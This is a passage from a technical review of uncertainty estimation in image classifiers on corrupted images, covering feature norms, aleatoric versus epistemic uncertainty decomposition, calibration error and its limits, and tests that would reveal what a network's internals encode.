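The argument holds exactly for the classifier with a single feature $x$ and a logit of $2x$, because the norm is the size of $x$, which on intact images gives the exact probability that the answer is right. On corrupted images, the norm no longer gives this probability. Adding noise of variance 3 raises the average norm from 1.17 to 1.79 but lowers accuracy, and halving the feature lowers the average norm to 0.58 but leaves accuracy unchanged. This is why the classifier's confidence was wrong in both cases.

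With several features, the link can fail even on intact images. If the weight vectors have length 1 and there are no biases, the difference between the cat and dog logits is

$$\|f\|(\cos\theta_{\text{cat}} - \cos\theta_{\text{dog}})$$

A difference of 0.5 between the two logits gives cat a probability of 62 per cent. The network can produce that difference with a norm of 1 and a cosine difference of 0.5, or with a norm of 4 and a cosine difference of 0.125, and the training loss is the same either way. So even when a network's probabilities are perfect, the norm need not reflect its uncertainty.

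Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Angular Visual Hardness*, tested ordinary ImageNet classifiers against human judgements. For 29,987 validation images, they used the share of people who had picked the image as an example of its class. They then calculated how closely three quantities in a ResNet-50 followed this share:

| Quantity | Strength of rank correlation with human choices |
|---|---|
| Angle to the right class, relative to the angles to all classes | 0.36 |
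| Probability of the right class | 0.325 |
| Feature norm, rescaled within each class | 0.0017 |

With so many images, even a correlation of about 0.011 would have been statistically significant. But comparing the norm with the other two quantities is unfair because both are calculated using the correct label. The highest probability for any class, or the softmax entropy, would be a fairer comparison. People may have rejected a picture because it was blurred, ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so their choices are only a rough measure of uncertainty, but a good signal of uncertainty should still have had some relation to them.

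The result was less uniform across networks. In AlexNet and VGG-19, average norms clearly differed between images that many people had picked and images that few had, but in ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 they hardly differed. Still, Chen and colleagues report no significant correlation in any of the four networks after rescaling within each class. The gaps in the older networks may therefore partly reflect classes that have both large norms and easy pictures. Chen and colleagues also added noise or reduced the contrast, and say their observations held for these images too.

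Changes during training support the same conclusion. The angles settled early, while the norms kept growing, even on validation images, which had not become any clearer. The growth could in principle reflect what the networks had learned, but a larger norm also lowers the loss on easy images without any improvement in the angles.

Meng and colleagues trained a face recognition network with an ordinary softmax loss, so the norm of its activations affected its probabilities. Across 512 images, the loss was almost independent of the norm. Kim and colleagues found a clear link between the norm and image quality when the norm had no effect on the probabilities. The first study compared the norm with loss and the second with image quality, but together they suggest that a norm can affect confidence without indicating which images are hard, and that it can track image quality even when it doesn't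 affect confidence.

Evidence from networks trained without labels is mixed. Draganov and colleagues report that images with larger activation norms were easier to classify correctly. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* (2023) examined ResNet-50 networks trained on small ImageNet images and applied to CIFAR-10. The correlation between the norm and the entropy of the predictions was only 0.14 to 0.26, depending on the training method.

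Yu and colleagues also changed the norm directly. They kept the direction of the final feature vector but replaced its norm with the one from their chosen block. This improved detection based on softmax confidence in all three CIFAR-10 networks, and in ResNet-18 the share of missed images fell from 50.6 to 35.6 per cent. At least for unfamiliar images, the final feature vector's norm was therefore not the best one in the network for setting confidence.

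None of these studies, and apparently no other published work, compares sharp but ambiguous pictures with degraded but unmistakable ones in an ordinary classifier. Such a test would need both ambiguous and unmistakable pictures, with sharp and degraded examples of each, and people's answers to establish which pictures are ambiguous. It should compare norms at several layers and only within one predicted class, because norms differ between classes. If sharp, ambiguous pictures had larger norms than degraded, unmistakable ones, the norm could not be a general measure of uncertainty about the class, though a probe might still find that uncertainty in the full pattern of activations.

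## Is the uncertainty caused by corruption aleatoric or epistemic?

Corruption can remove information from an image and make it unfamiliar to the classifier, and these effects correspond roughly to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Noise that hides the details distinguishing cats from dogs raises aleatoric uncertainty, because no observer can be sure which animal is shown. The same noise can also raise epistemic uncertainty if it gives the photograph a grainy texture that was absent from the network's training data.

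The balance between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on training. Suppose a photograph is so noisy that even an ideal observer would give cat and dog 50 per cent each. Two networks trained only on clean photographs respond differently to the unfamiliar texture, and one gives cat 90 per cent while the other gives dog 90 per cent. Both then train on noisy photographs, learn that pictures like this one show cats as often as dogs, and give each animal 50 per cent. Training has removed the epistemic uncertainty behind their disagreement, leaving the aleatoric uncertainty caused by the noise.

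### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

To tell the two situations apart, researchers collect several predictions for the same image. They may train an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random weights, or run one network repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off, which is called Monte Carlo dropout. If $p^{(m)}$ is the prediction of member $m$ out of $M$, and $\bar p$ is the average prediction, then

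$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(m)}\,\|\,\bar p\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the average entropy of the members' predictions. The epistemic term is their average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the shared mean, so it measures disagreement and is zero when all members agree. For the cat-or-dog photograph, in bits:

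| | Members' predictions | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on noise | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| After training on noise | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average prediction is the same in both rows, so its entropy alone could not distinguish them.

The terms are only estimates, and corruption can make them wrong. For example, two copies of the one-feature classifier, both trained on clean readings, give a confidence of 88.1 per cent for a noisy reading of $x = 1$, but the correct probability is 62.2 per cent. Because both copies make the same error, the formula gives no epistemic uncertainty. It gives 0.527 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, whereas the correct probability has an entropy of 0.956 bits.

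*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) points out that the formula also limits the epistemic estimate when the aleatoric one is high, because their sum, total uncertainty, has a maximum. With two classes, that maximum is 1 bit, so if the aleatoric estimate is 0.9 bits, the epistemic estimate can be at most 0.1. If the classes are equally common and every member's predictions drift towards the training frequencies on unfamiliar images, the epistemic estimate approaches zero on those images, where it should be highest.

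### How the estimates behave on ImageNet

Mucsányi and colleagues compared 18 uncertainty methods on ImageNet and 19 on CIFAR-10. The formula applies to the twelve that produce a whole distribution of predictions. Its aleatoric and epistemic terms ranked images similarly, though their rankings should often differ if they measured different things. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two terms ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

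They also tested each kind of uncertainty separately, this time allowing any score that a method could supply. Their reference for aleatoric uncertainty was the entropy of the labels that several people gave each image. On ImageNet, nearly all methods had a rank correlation with this entropy of 0.37 to 0.46. The epistemic test was to detect ImageNet-C images of severity 2, and the scores that did best on it were often not based on disagreement between members.

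The Mahalanobis distance did best at detecting the corrupted images and was uncorrelated with human disagreement. Mucsányi and colleagues see this as a promising way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The distance had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with an ordinary network's uncertainty. However, they had tuned the Mahalanobis detector on ImageNet-C corruptions of severity 2, and its lead disappeared at severity 3. A detector of unusual fine detail could also identify corrupted images and be uncorrelated with human disagreement, without measuring what the network doesn't know about the class.

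Researchers disagree about how much the high correlations prove. De Jong and colleagues show that if the two kinds of uncertainty tend to occur in the same images, accurate estimates of them must also be correlated. Mucsányi and colleagues had considered this, since ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet and networks therefore know less about them. They put the unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less, far below 0.78. But they obtained this figure by correlating human disagreement with a model's epistemic estimates, and random errors in either would make it too low. The real limit could be higher, though it would have to be much higher to explain correlations near 0.99.

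### The same damage under opposite labels

Mucsányi and colleagues use corruption to test epistemic uncertainty. So do Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, which studies networks that classify every pixel of a medical image. They blurred lung scans, added noise or changed the contrast, and expected the epistemic estimate to detect these changes better than the aleatoric one. The 2020 study of medical image translation, by contrast, added Gaussian noise to scans and expected aleatoric uncertainty to rise. Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò (2026), in *GEM-FI*, also used an aleatoric score to detect corruption in handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. Gaussian noise is one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so one paper treats it as a source of epistemic uncertainty and another as a source of aleatoric uncertainty.

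Either label is defensible, because noise causes both kinds of uncertainty. But a rise in an estimate as noise increases doesn't prove that the estimate measures the kind the researcher assigned to the noise. If the aleatoric and epistemic estimates both rise with noise, each can pass a test designed for it.

The models in *GEM-FI* are evidential, meaning they estimate both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. They give each class a positive number. A class's probability is its share of the total, and the total represents how much evidence the model has. With two classes, the outputs (50, 50) and (1, 1) both give each class a probability of 50 per cent, but (50, 50) represents far more evidence. Mohammed and colleagues use the highest class probability as the aleatoric score and the total evidence as the epistemic one.

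Mohammed and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. Detection using their full model's aleatoric score reached 90.4 on corrupted digits but only 59.4 on CIFAR-10 images of severity 2. They explain that a mildly corrupted image may still contain enough evidence for a confident answer. The aleatoric score should then stay low, so poor detection is not necessarily a fault.

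They report both aleatoric and epistemic scores for images from entirely different datasets, and the two often performed about equally well. The full model's aleatoric score reached 90.3 in distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images, and its epistemic score reached 90.2. The figures for DAEDL, an earlier evidential method, were 88.16 and 88.19. A simpler version of their model did better with the aleatoric score (89.4) than with the epistemic score (84.0). De Jong and colleagues found much the same when they left one class out of training and tried to detect it afterwards. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, also describes the reverse pattern, where epistemic estimates predict disagreement between human annotators as well as aleatoric ones do.

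Segmentation results give more support to the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues trained 19 combinations of aleatoric and epistemic methods on three medical datasets, each with several experts' outlines for every image. They tested whether the epistemic estimate was better at detecting unfamiliar images and whether the aleatoric estimate better matched disagreement between the experts. Both were true for most models and tasks, and ensembles performed best. One dataset included eye photographs from other cameras, so not all the unfamiliar images were synthetic.

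Even so, the two kinds were not cleanly separated. In models without an ensemble, how well they detected unfamiliar images also depended on the aleatoric method, which it should not. In every combination with an epistemic method, the members made nearly the same predictions for unfamiliar images, so the epistemic estimate averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric one and the total was little more than the aleatoric estimate. Christensen and colleagues suspect that ensembles do better because their members train independently and so differ more.

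### Is the division well defined?

The case for distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is mainly practical. Hüllermeier and Waegeman link the need for this distinction to the growing use of machine learning in applications with safety requirements. In an example from de Jong and colleagues, a person may be able to name an object that is clearly visible in a photograph but unfamiliar to the network. If something blocks the view of the object, asking a person won't help, and the best remedy is to take another picture. A system that could tell these cases apart could choose the right remedy.

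If another picture can reduce the uncertainty caused by corruption, that uncertainty is not irreducible. *JUCAL* (2026) keeps the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by defining aleatoric uncertainty relative to the input, as what remains for someone who knows the exact class probabilities given that input. Measuring additional features can reduce it by changing the problem. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) goes further, arguing that the division is unambiguous only within a chosen model. A coin toss is normally a matter of chance, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, and the uncertainty would then count as missing knowledge.

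The aleatoric uncertainty of a corrupted image depends on the population it comes from as well as on the input. In the one-feature model, a reading of $x = 1$ has an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.527 bits if all images are clean and 0.956 bits if all of them have noise of variance 3. If half are noisy and nothing reveals which, the correct probability is 77.4 per cent and the uncertainty is 0.771 bits. All three figures are correct for the same input, so a paper that calls noise aleatoric needs to state how common the noise is and whether the observer knows it is there.

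*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues, more fundamentally, that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two quantities. "Aleatoric" may refer to randomness in the training data, randomness in the test data, the average entropy of an ensemble's members, or the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training. These can all differ. The terms of the entropy formula are only estimates of how much uncertainty further data would leave or remove, and they can be badly wrong.

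In the cat-or-dog example, the formula gives 0.531 bits of epistemic uncertainty before the networks train on noisy images, which suggests that more data would reduce the total uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. But the total is still 1 bit after that training. The networks' disagreement did indicate ignorance, but they needed to learn that the photograph has too little information to tell a cat from a dog.

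Young finds a contradiction between two standard claims about epistemic uncertainty, that it is the disagreement term and that it is the part that more training data removes. The proof uses the hidden-bit example, in which more data of the same type never helps. Young resolves the contradiction by making reducibility depend on which data one may collect. On this view, a network's ignorance about noise might remain after training on any number of clean photographs but disappear after training on a modest number of noisy ones.

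A few noisy pictures in a large collection may not be enough. Young shows that the number of examples a model needs grows in inverse proportion to the share that are informative. If one photograph in 100,000 is noisy, a training set of 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. More of the same data would eventually help, but in that case this makes little practical difference.

Disagreement between ensemble members is also a flawed measure of epistemic uncertainty. Young proves that it can shrink to zero while the epistemic uncertainty stays constant. In another setting, where the networks fit their training data exactly, doubling the scale of their random starting weights quadruples the variance between members. De Jong and colleagues found a similar dependence on a model setting in practice. When they varied the share of units that dropout switches off from 10 to 90 per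 cent, the separation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates changed markedly and was best at 60 per cent.

So the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be defined precisely for a given input, population and source of further data. Few studies of corrupted images specify all three, and even with a precise definition, the formula may not estimate the right quantities.

### Changing one kind at a time

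De Jong and colleagues avoided corrupted images in their main tests. A network may have learned from its training photographs that blurred pictures are ambiguous, so blurring a test image could raise both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Corrupting the training images has a similar problem, because it may make the link between picture and label more random or merely harder to learn.

They ran two other experiments instead. In the first, they trained networks on between 1 and 100 per cent of the training set. Fewer examples increase ignorance but do not make the data noisier, so only the epistemic estimate should change. In the second, they randomly changed between 0 and 100 per cent of the training labels and left the images unchanged. This makes the labels less predictable, so the aleatoric estimate should rise while the epistemic one stays about the same. In both experiments, they used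 the loss of accuracy to track the uncertainty they had added.

For ImageNet, three networks were trained from scratch at each of four training-set sizes and four levels of label noise. The table shows how strongly each estimate correlates with the error rate.

| | Training-set size varied | Label noise varied |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic estimate | 0.974 (should be 1) | 0.015 (should be 0) |
| Aleatoric estimate | 0.947 (should be 0) | 0.999 (should be 1) |

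The epistemic estimate behaved almost perfectly, but the aleatoric estimate responded to both changes. On CIFAR-10, it usually rose as the training set grew, even though the labels were no noisier. This may be because networks trained on few images make overconfident individual predictions.

The result depends on how the networks were trained. De Jong and colleagues also fine-tuned three copies of an ImageNet-trained network on CIFAR-10. The epistemic estimates were very small, and each estimate correlated above 0.9 with the kind of uncertainty that should not have affected it. The copies started from the same weights, so they may have been too similar for their predictions to differ much.

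Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, found an even sharper contrast. They randomly replaced 10 to 50 per cent of the training labels and measured how much the aleatoric and epistemic estimates changed on clean test images. When they trained all layers of a small network on CIFAR-10 to represent uncertainty, the epistemic estimate changed by at most 0.04 per cent for every 1 per cent change in the aleatoric one. When they kept the layers of a pretrained network fixed and trained only a new output stage, it changed by between 0.74 and 1.83 per cent. They attribute the difference to the training method, but the two networks also had different architectures.

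Toure and Stephens suggest that pretraining may also explain much of the entanglement in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, who used pretrained networks for ImageNet. But pretraining can't be the whole explanation. According to de Jong and colleagues, the benchmark's CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch, and their aleatoric and epistemic estimates were correlated even more strongly.

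Label noise has a calculable effect on the correct prediction, but it is a poor substitute for noise in a picture. If a researcher replaces half of the labels in a ten-class set at random, the correct prediction for a clear photograph of a cat becomes 55 per cent for cat and 5 per cent for each other class. This prediction has an entropy of 2.42 bits out of a possible 3.32, although the photograph is still clear. Christensen and colleagues object to a similar use of random label changes in segmentation, because a simple hand-written rule could reproduce that kind of ambiguity perfectly. The effect of blur is harder to calculate because it differs from picture to picture. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that their tests concern averages over a dataset, so an estimate could pass them and still be wrong about individual images.

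A closer equivalent for pixel noise would keep a set of noisy test images fixed and vary only the number of similarly noisy training images. If the predictions of separately trained networks converged as that number grew, the entropy of the final predictions for each test image would approximate its aleatoric uncertainty. The distance between the earlier and final predictions would indicate the earlier epistemic uncertainty. The approximation would fail if the networks converged on a crude rule, such as comparing images with class averages, so the researcher would also have to check that they used the detail remaining in the noisy images.

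## What does good calibration on corrupted images show about a network's internals?

Most studies that use corrupted images to test uncertainty don't separate its aleatoric and epistemic parts. They compare a network's stated confidence with how often its answers are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, a researcher sorts $N$ predictions by confidence into $M$ groups, called bins, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins:

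$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. Suppose a network's 1,000 predictions fall into two bins. The first holds 600 predictions, with a mean confidence of 90 per cent and an accuracy of 80 per cent. The second holds 400, with a mean confidence of 60 per cent and an accuracy of 55 per cent. The calibration error is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 5 = 8$ percentage points. This figure depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and it uses only the probability of the chosen class.

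### Calibration error rises with severity

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues published what they believed was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then tested each on 80 corrupted versions of its test set. They compared the ordinary softmax output with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and several methods that learn a distribution over the weights.

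Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. The researcher picks the $T$ that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels on held-out images. Halving the logits of the cat photograph amounted to temperature scaling with $T = 2$, which lowered the confidence without changing the answer.

The table gives the median and upper quartile of the calibration errors on the corrupted test sets, in percentage points.

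| | Ordinary softmax | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4 | 12.9 | 10.9 | 5.3 |

Calibration got worse as the corruption became more severe, with every method tested. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images worked well on clean and mildly corrupted images but left a large calibration error on badly corrupted ones. As with the one-feature classifier, no single rescaling works for every kind and degree of corruption.

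Ensembles did best in three of the four rows. Five members were enough for most of the gain, and single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals, so size alone does not explain the advantage. But an ensemble's confidence is an average that the researcher computes after all ten networks have run. That average may not exist inside any of them, so an ensemble's good calibration is weak evidence about the internals of a single network.

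A network can be poorly calibrated even if its entropy rises as its accuracy falls. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues showed this in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) by slanting CIFAR-10 images more and more strongly until accuracy was almost at chance. Entropy rose with the distortion in every version of the network they tested, but so did the calibration error, so rising entropy can come from a network whose confidence falls much too slowly.

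### Results from 2025

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied realistic changes in images rather than synthetic damage. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks in which the test images differed from the training images in, for example, the scanner, tissue-staining method or location. Ensembles again improved calibration. Networks that started from large pretrained models were also better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, and a comparison of model sizes suggested that pretraining was the cause.

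For single networks, the most reliable improvement came from adding photographs of textures to the images used for recalibration. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one texture for every ten ordinary images and labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every class. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, including those with mammograms and tissue samples, which look nothing like the textures. With these additions, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data.

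Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, the temperature. Fitting it partly to textures with evenly spread labels raises it, which lowers confidence on every image, including familiar ones. Calibration on unshifted images did get worse in several tasks. Calibration under shift improved because confidence fell overall, while the features the network computed for each image did not change. In ensembles, where averaging already lowers confidence, adding the textures often made calibration worse.

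Models that state their confidence in words have been less well calibrated. *Know What You do Not Know* tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on questions about photographs with Gaussian noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression at five severities. People checked more than 3,700 answers by hand. The models mostly stated a confidence between 80 and 100 per cent, and this fell more slowly than their accuracy as severity increased, so their calibration error rose. On 29 deliberately hard questions, a linear fit of calibration error against severity had an R² between 0.68 and 0.95, depending on the model and the corruption. When asked to count objects and give a 95 per cent confidence interval, the models mostly gave intervals that contained the true number less than 25 per cent of the time.

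All three models are several generations old and each set of questions was small, but the study's handling of refusals still matters for how to read such results. At high severities the models sometimes declined to answer, and the study left these cases out of the calibration error. GPT-4V declined most often under defocus blur on the easier questions, and also had the lowest calibration error. Its refusals may have contained information about the image damage that its stated percentages did not.

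### A perfectly calibrated severity detector

Low calibration error doesn't show that a network can identify which images it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a classifier is right for 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30 per cent of images at severities 1 to 5, with the five severities equally common. A second program measures the severity of each image, perhaps from the amount of fine detail, and looks up the classifier's accuracy at that severity in a list. It assigns a confidence of 70 per cent to every image at severity 1, 60 per cent to every image at severity 2, and so on. Confidence equals accuracy in each bin, so the calibration error is 0.

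The area under the ROC curve measures how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 100 images at each severity, the 250 right and 250 wrong answers form 62,500 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 35,500 of them, and the two are tied in 11,500. The area is therefore $(35{,}500 + 5{,}750)/62{,}500 = 0.66$.

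The program gives every image at a given severity the same confidence, so the area within each severity is 0.50. The 0.66 comes entirely from giving higher confidence at severity 1, where images are easier to classify, than at severity 5. The program would give the same confidence to a blurred picture of an unmistakable school bus and an equally blurred one of an animal that could be a husky or a wolf.

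The limiting case is a program that assigns 50 per cent confidence to every image. This matches its average accuracy, so its calibration error is also 0, and its area is 0.50 even over the pooled images. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried this on a real network, a vision transformer with 85.1 per cent accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures. They measured its mean accuracy on 10,000 images and used that number as the confidence for each of 40,000 others, without changing the network's answers.

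| Vision transformer on ImageNet | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9.42 points | 0.65 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.59 points | 0.57 |
| Same confidence for every image | 0.18 points | 1.45 |

Assigning the same confidence to every prediction gave a lower calibration error than every serious method. The weakness of this approach showed in the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the correct class gets more probability. Chidambaram and Ge point out that many influential papers report mainly accuracy and calibration error, and readers cannot detect a constant confidence from those two figures.

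Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, explain what the calibration error leaves out. If one scores a prediction by its squared error, the expected score has three parts:

$$\text{expected score} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

The grouping loss arises when the classifier assigns the same confidence to images with different true probabilities. The irreducible loss would remain even if the classifier output the true probability for each image.

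Suppose that each answer in the severity example has either a 90 or a 10 per cent chance of being right, depending on the picture, and that the 10 per cent pictures are more common at higher severities. A third program outputs the correct chance for each picture as its confidence. The squared error is the squared difference between the stated confidence and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong.

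| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Area, pooled | Area within one severity | Grouping loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy at that severity | 0 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Chance for that picture | 0 | 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 |

All three are perfectly calibrated, but only the last depends on the content of the individual picture. Even so, the severity detector makes no mistake, because an observer who knew only how severely an image was corrupted should state exactly these probabilities.

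### Recalibration with corrupted images

Some published methods work much like the severity detector. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) took a set of 5,000 labelled images, made five copies of it pixelated at increasing strengths, and fitted a separate temperature to the original set and to each copy. Given a new batch of unlabelled images, their method in effect estimates the damage from the network's mean confidence on the batch, then applies the temperature of the set whose mean confidence is closest.

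The method also worked on some images that were not pixelated. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings, it reduced the calibration error from 22.3 to 10.7 points, compared with 16.1 for a temperature fitted on clean photographs. A random sample of 100 images from the batch was enough to choose the temperature. The method did not help on Office-Home, where a network trained on one style of picture, such as clip art, has to classify another, such as product photographs. The average error there was 14.3 points with the method and 14.0 without recalibration.

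The method applies the same temperature to every image in a batch, so it adds no information about which images are doubtful. It does keep the network's existing differences in confidence between images, which the severity detector lacks. The final calibration error depends on both the batch-wide correction and those existing differences, and is not enough to determine how much each contributes.

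In a simpler use of corrupted images, Tomani and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the validation images at ten strengths, chosen so that accuracy fell in even steps to chance, and fitted one temperature to the whole mixture. For a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average calibration error on rotated, slanted and otherwise transformed images from 15.8 to 5.3 points, compared with a temperature fitted on clean images. For a VGG-19 on ImageNet, the temperature fitted on noisy images raised the error from 4.5 to 9.3 points, although another recalibration method fitted to the same images lowered it to 2.9. Recalibration of this kind happens entirely after the network has computed its logits, so the CIFAR-10 network had the same internals when its error was 15.8 points as when it was 5.3.

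*Know What You do Not Know* only tested existing vision-language models, while *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025) trains them, which can change their internals. It uses pictures in which local changes create different degrees of visual ambiguity. After this training, the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely. They may have learned to judge how well the remaining evidence supports an answer, or they may have learned to give low percentages when regions are heavily altered, which would again make them severity detectors. Comparing the confidence they state for right and wrong answers at a single strength of alteration would help to distinguish these explanations.

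### A badly calibrated network can still have a signal

A network that is overconfident on noisy images may still rank them correctly by how doubtful they are, so poor calibration doesn't show that it lacks information about uncertainty either. The one-feature classifier is an extreme case. Noise makes it badly overconfident, but the size of $x$ still orders the images perfectly. Rescaling the logits restores the exact probabilities because the feature already carried all the information needed and only the scale of the output was wrong.

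Temperature scaling can change which of two images has the higher confidence, but only if there are more than two classes. Suppose the top class for image A leads one rival by 2 logits and the other classes have negligible probability, while the top class for image B leads each of its nine rivals by 5 logits. At a temperature of 1, the confidence is 88 per cent for A and 94 per cent for B. At a temperature of 2, it is 73 per cent for A and 58 per cent for B, because B's top class loses probability to nine rivals instead of one.

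This helps to explain a result in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023). The paper recalibrated a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, cutting its calibration error from 41 to 3 points, and tested how well two scores could detect its mistakes. One score, Doctor, is 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. The other, Rel-U, learns from examples of right and wrong answers which combinations of probable classes, such as cat and dog, tend to accompany mistakes.

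| Score | Mistakes missed before recalibration | Mistakes missed after |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 76.0% | 55.4% |
| Rel-U | 51.7% | 53.0% |

In each case, the threshold accepted 95 per cent of the right answers. Rel-U was about as good at finding mistakes in the badly calibrated output as in the rescaled output. The calibration error of 41 points had not shown that the output contained this much information about which answers were wrong. Doctor could use the same information only after the rescaling.

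### When calibrated behaviour is enough

For some purposes, it doesn't matter to a user how a network arrives at its confidence, as long as predictions made with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. Someone who wants to know how many of tomorrow's 10,000 pictures a classifier will get wrong needs only the average confidence, and a hospital deciding whether a new scanner is good enough can compare averages too.

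The severity detector is also useful for rejecting images. Rejecting every image at severities 4 and 5 raises accuracy from 50 per cent on all images to 60 per cent on the rest. Unlike the constant predictor, the detector also stays calibrated if the mix of severities changes. If a week of fog makes every image severity 5, the constant predictor still gives a confidence of 50 per cent but is right only 30 per cent of the time.

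But during that week the severity detector gives every picture the same confidence, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. The program that gives each picture its true chance of being classified correctly could still pick out the quarter where that chance is 90 per cent. A car that has to adjust how far it relies on its camera from frame to frame needs confidence that differs between pictures in this way.

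Decisions about individual people raise the same problem. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a calibrated test that assigns a cancer risk of 60 per cent to a group of patients. Half of them might be certain to have cancer while the other half have a risk of 20 per cent. The test would still be calibrated, because the average risk in the group is 60 per cent. But if a treatment is worth its side effects only above a risk of 50 per cent, a doctor who relies on the test will treat everyone, including the half who would be better off without it.

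Good calibration under tested conditions also doesn't guarantee good calibration under others. For example, a severity detector that relies on missing fine detail would misjudge pixel noise. Whether a network could fail this way depends on how it produces its confidence, so a user who expects new kinds of damage has a reason to care about its internals.

### Measurements that would support a claim about internals

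The most direct addition is to calculate the area under the ROC curve separately for each corruption at each severity. Dadalto and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 images at severity 5, using scores they had tuned only on clean images. The table shows the results for Doctor.

| Corruption at severity 5 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| JPEG compression | 0.81 | 0.81 |
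| Defocus blur | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Impulse noise | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.60 | 0.70 |

A detector that responded only to corruption severity would score 0.50 in every row. Both networks always scored higher, so their outputs distinguish between images with the same nominal severity. The margin was small under some corruptions, and these varied by network. ResNet-34 discriminated least under Gaussian noise and DenseNet-121 under Gaussian blur. Averaging over all corruptions and severities would have hidden these differences.

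Even within one severity, an area under the ROC curve above 0.50 can have causes other than uncertainty about the class. The same noise setting damages a low-contrast picture more than a high-contrast one, so a signal that only tracks damage to the image could still score above chance. Researchers could check this by comparing only pictures with similar contrast and detail. If the network assigns many corrupted images to one class, a signal for that class can also appear to predict correctness, so researchers should make the comparison within each true class as well.

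Perez-Lebel and colleagues offer a test that can use the features directly. It divides images with the same stated confidence into regions according to their features. Suppose that among images with a confidence of 70 per cent, accuracy is 60 per cent in one region and 80 per cent in another of equal size. The confidence then doesn't reflect a 20-point difference in accuracy that the features contain, and the grouping loss is at least 0.01 in squared error. The true loss may be larger, because accuracy can also vary within each region. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found such losses in pretrained vision and language networks, notably on shifted data.

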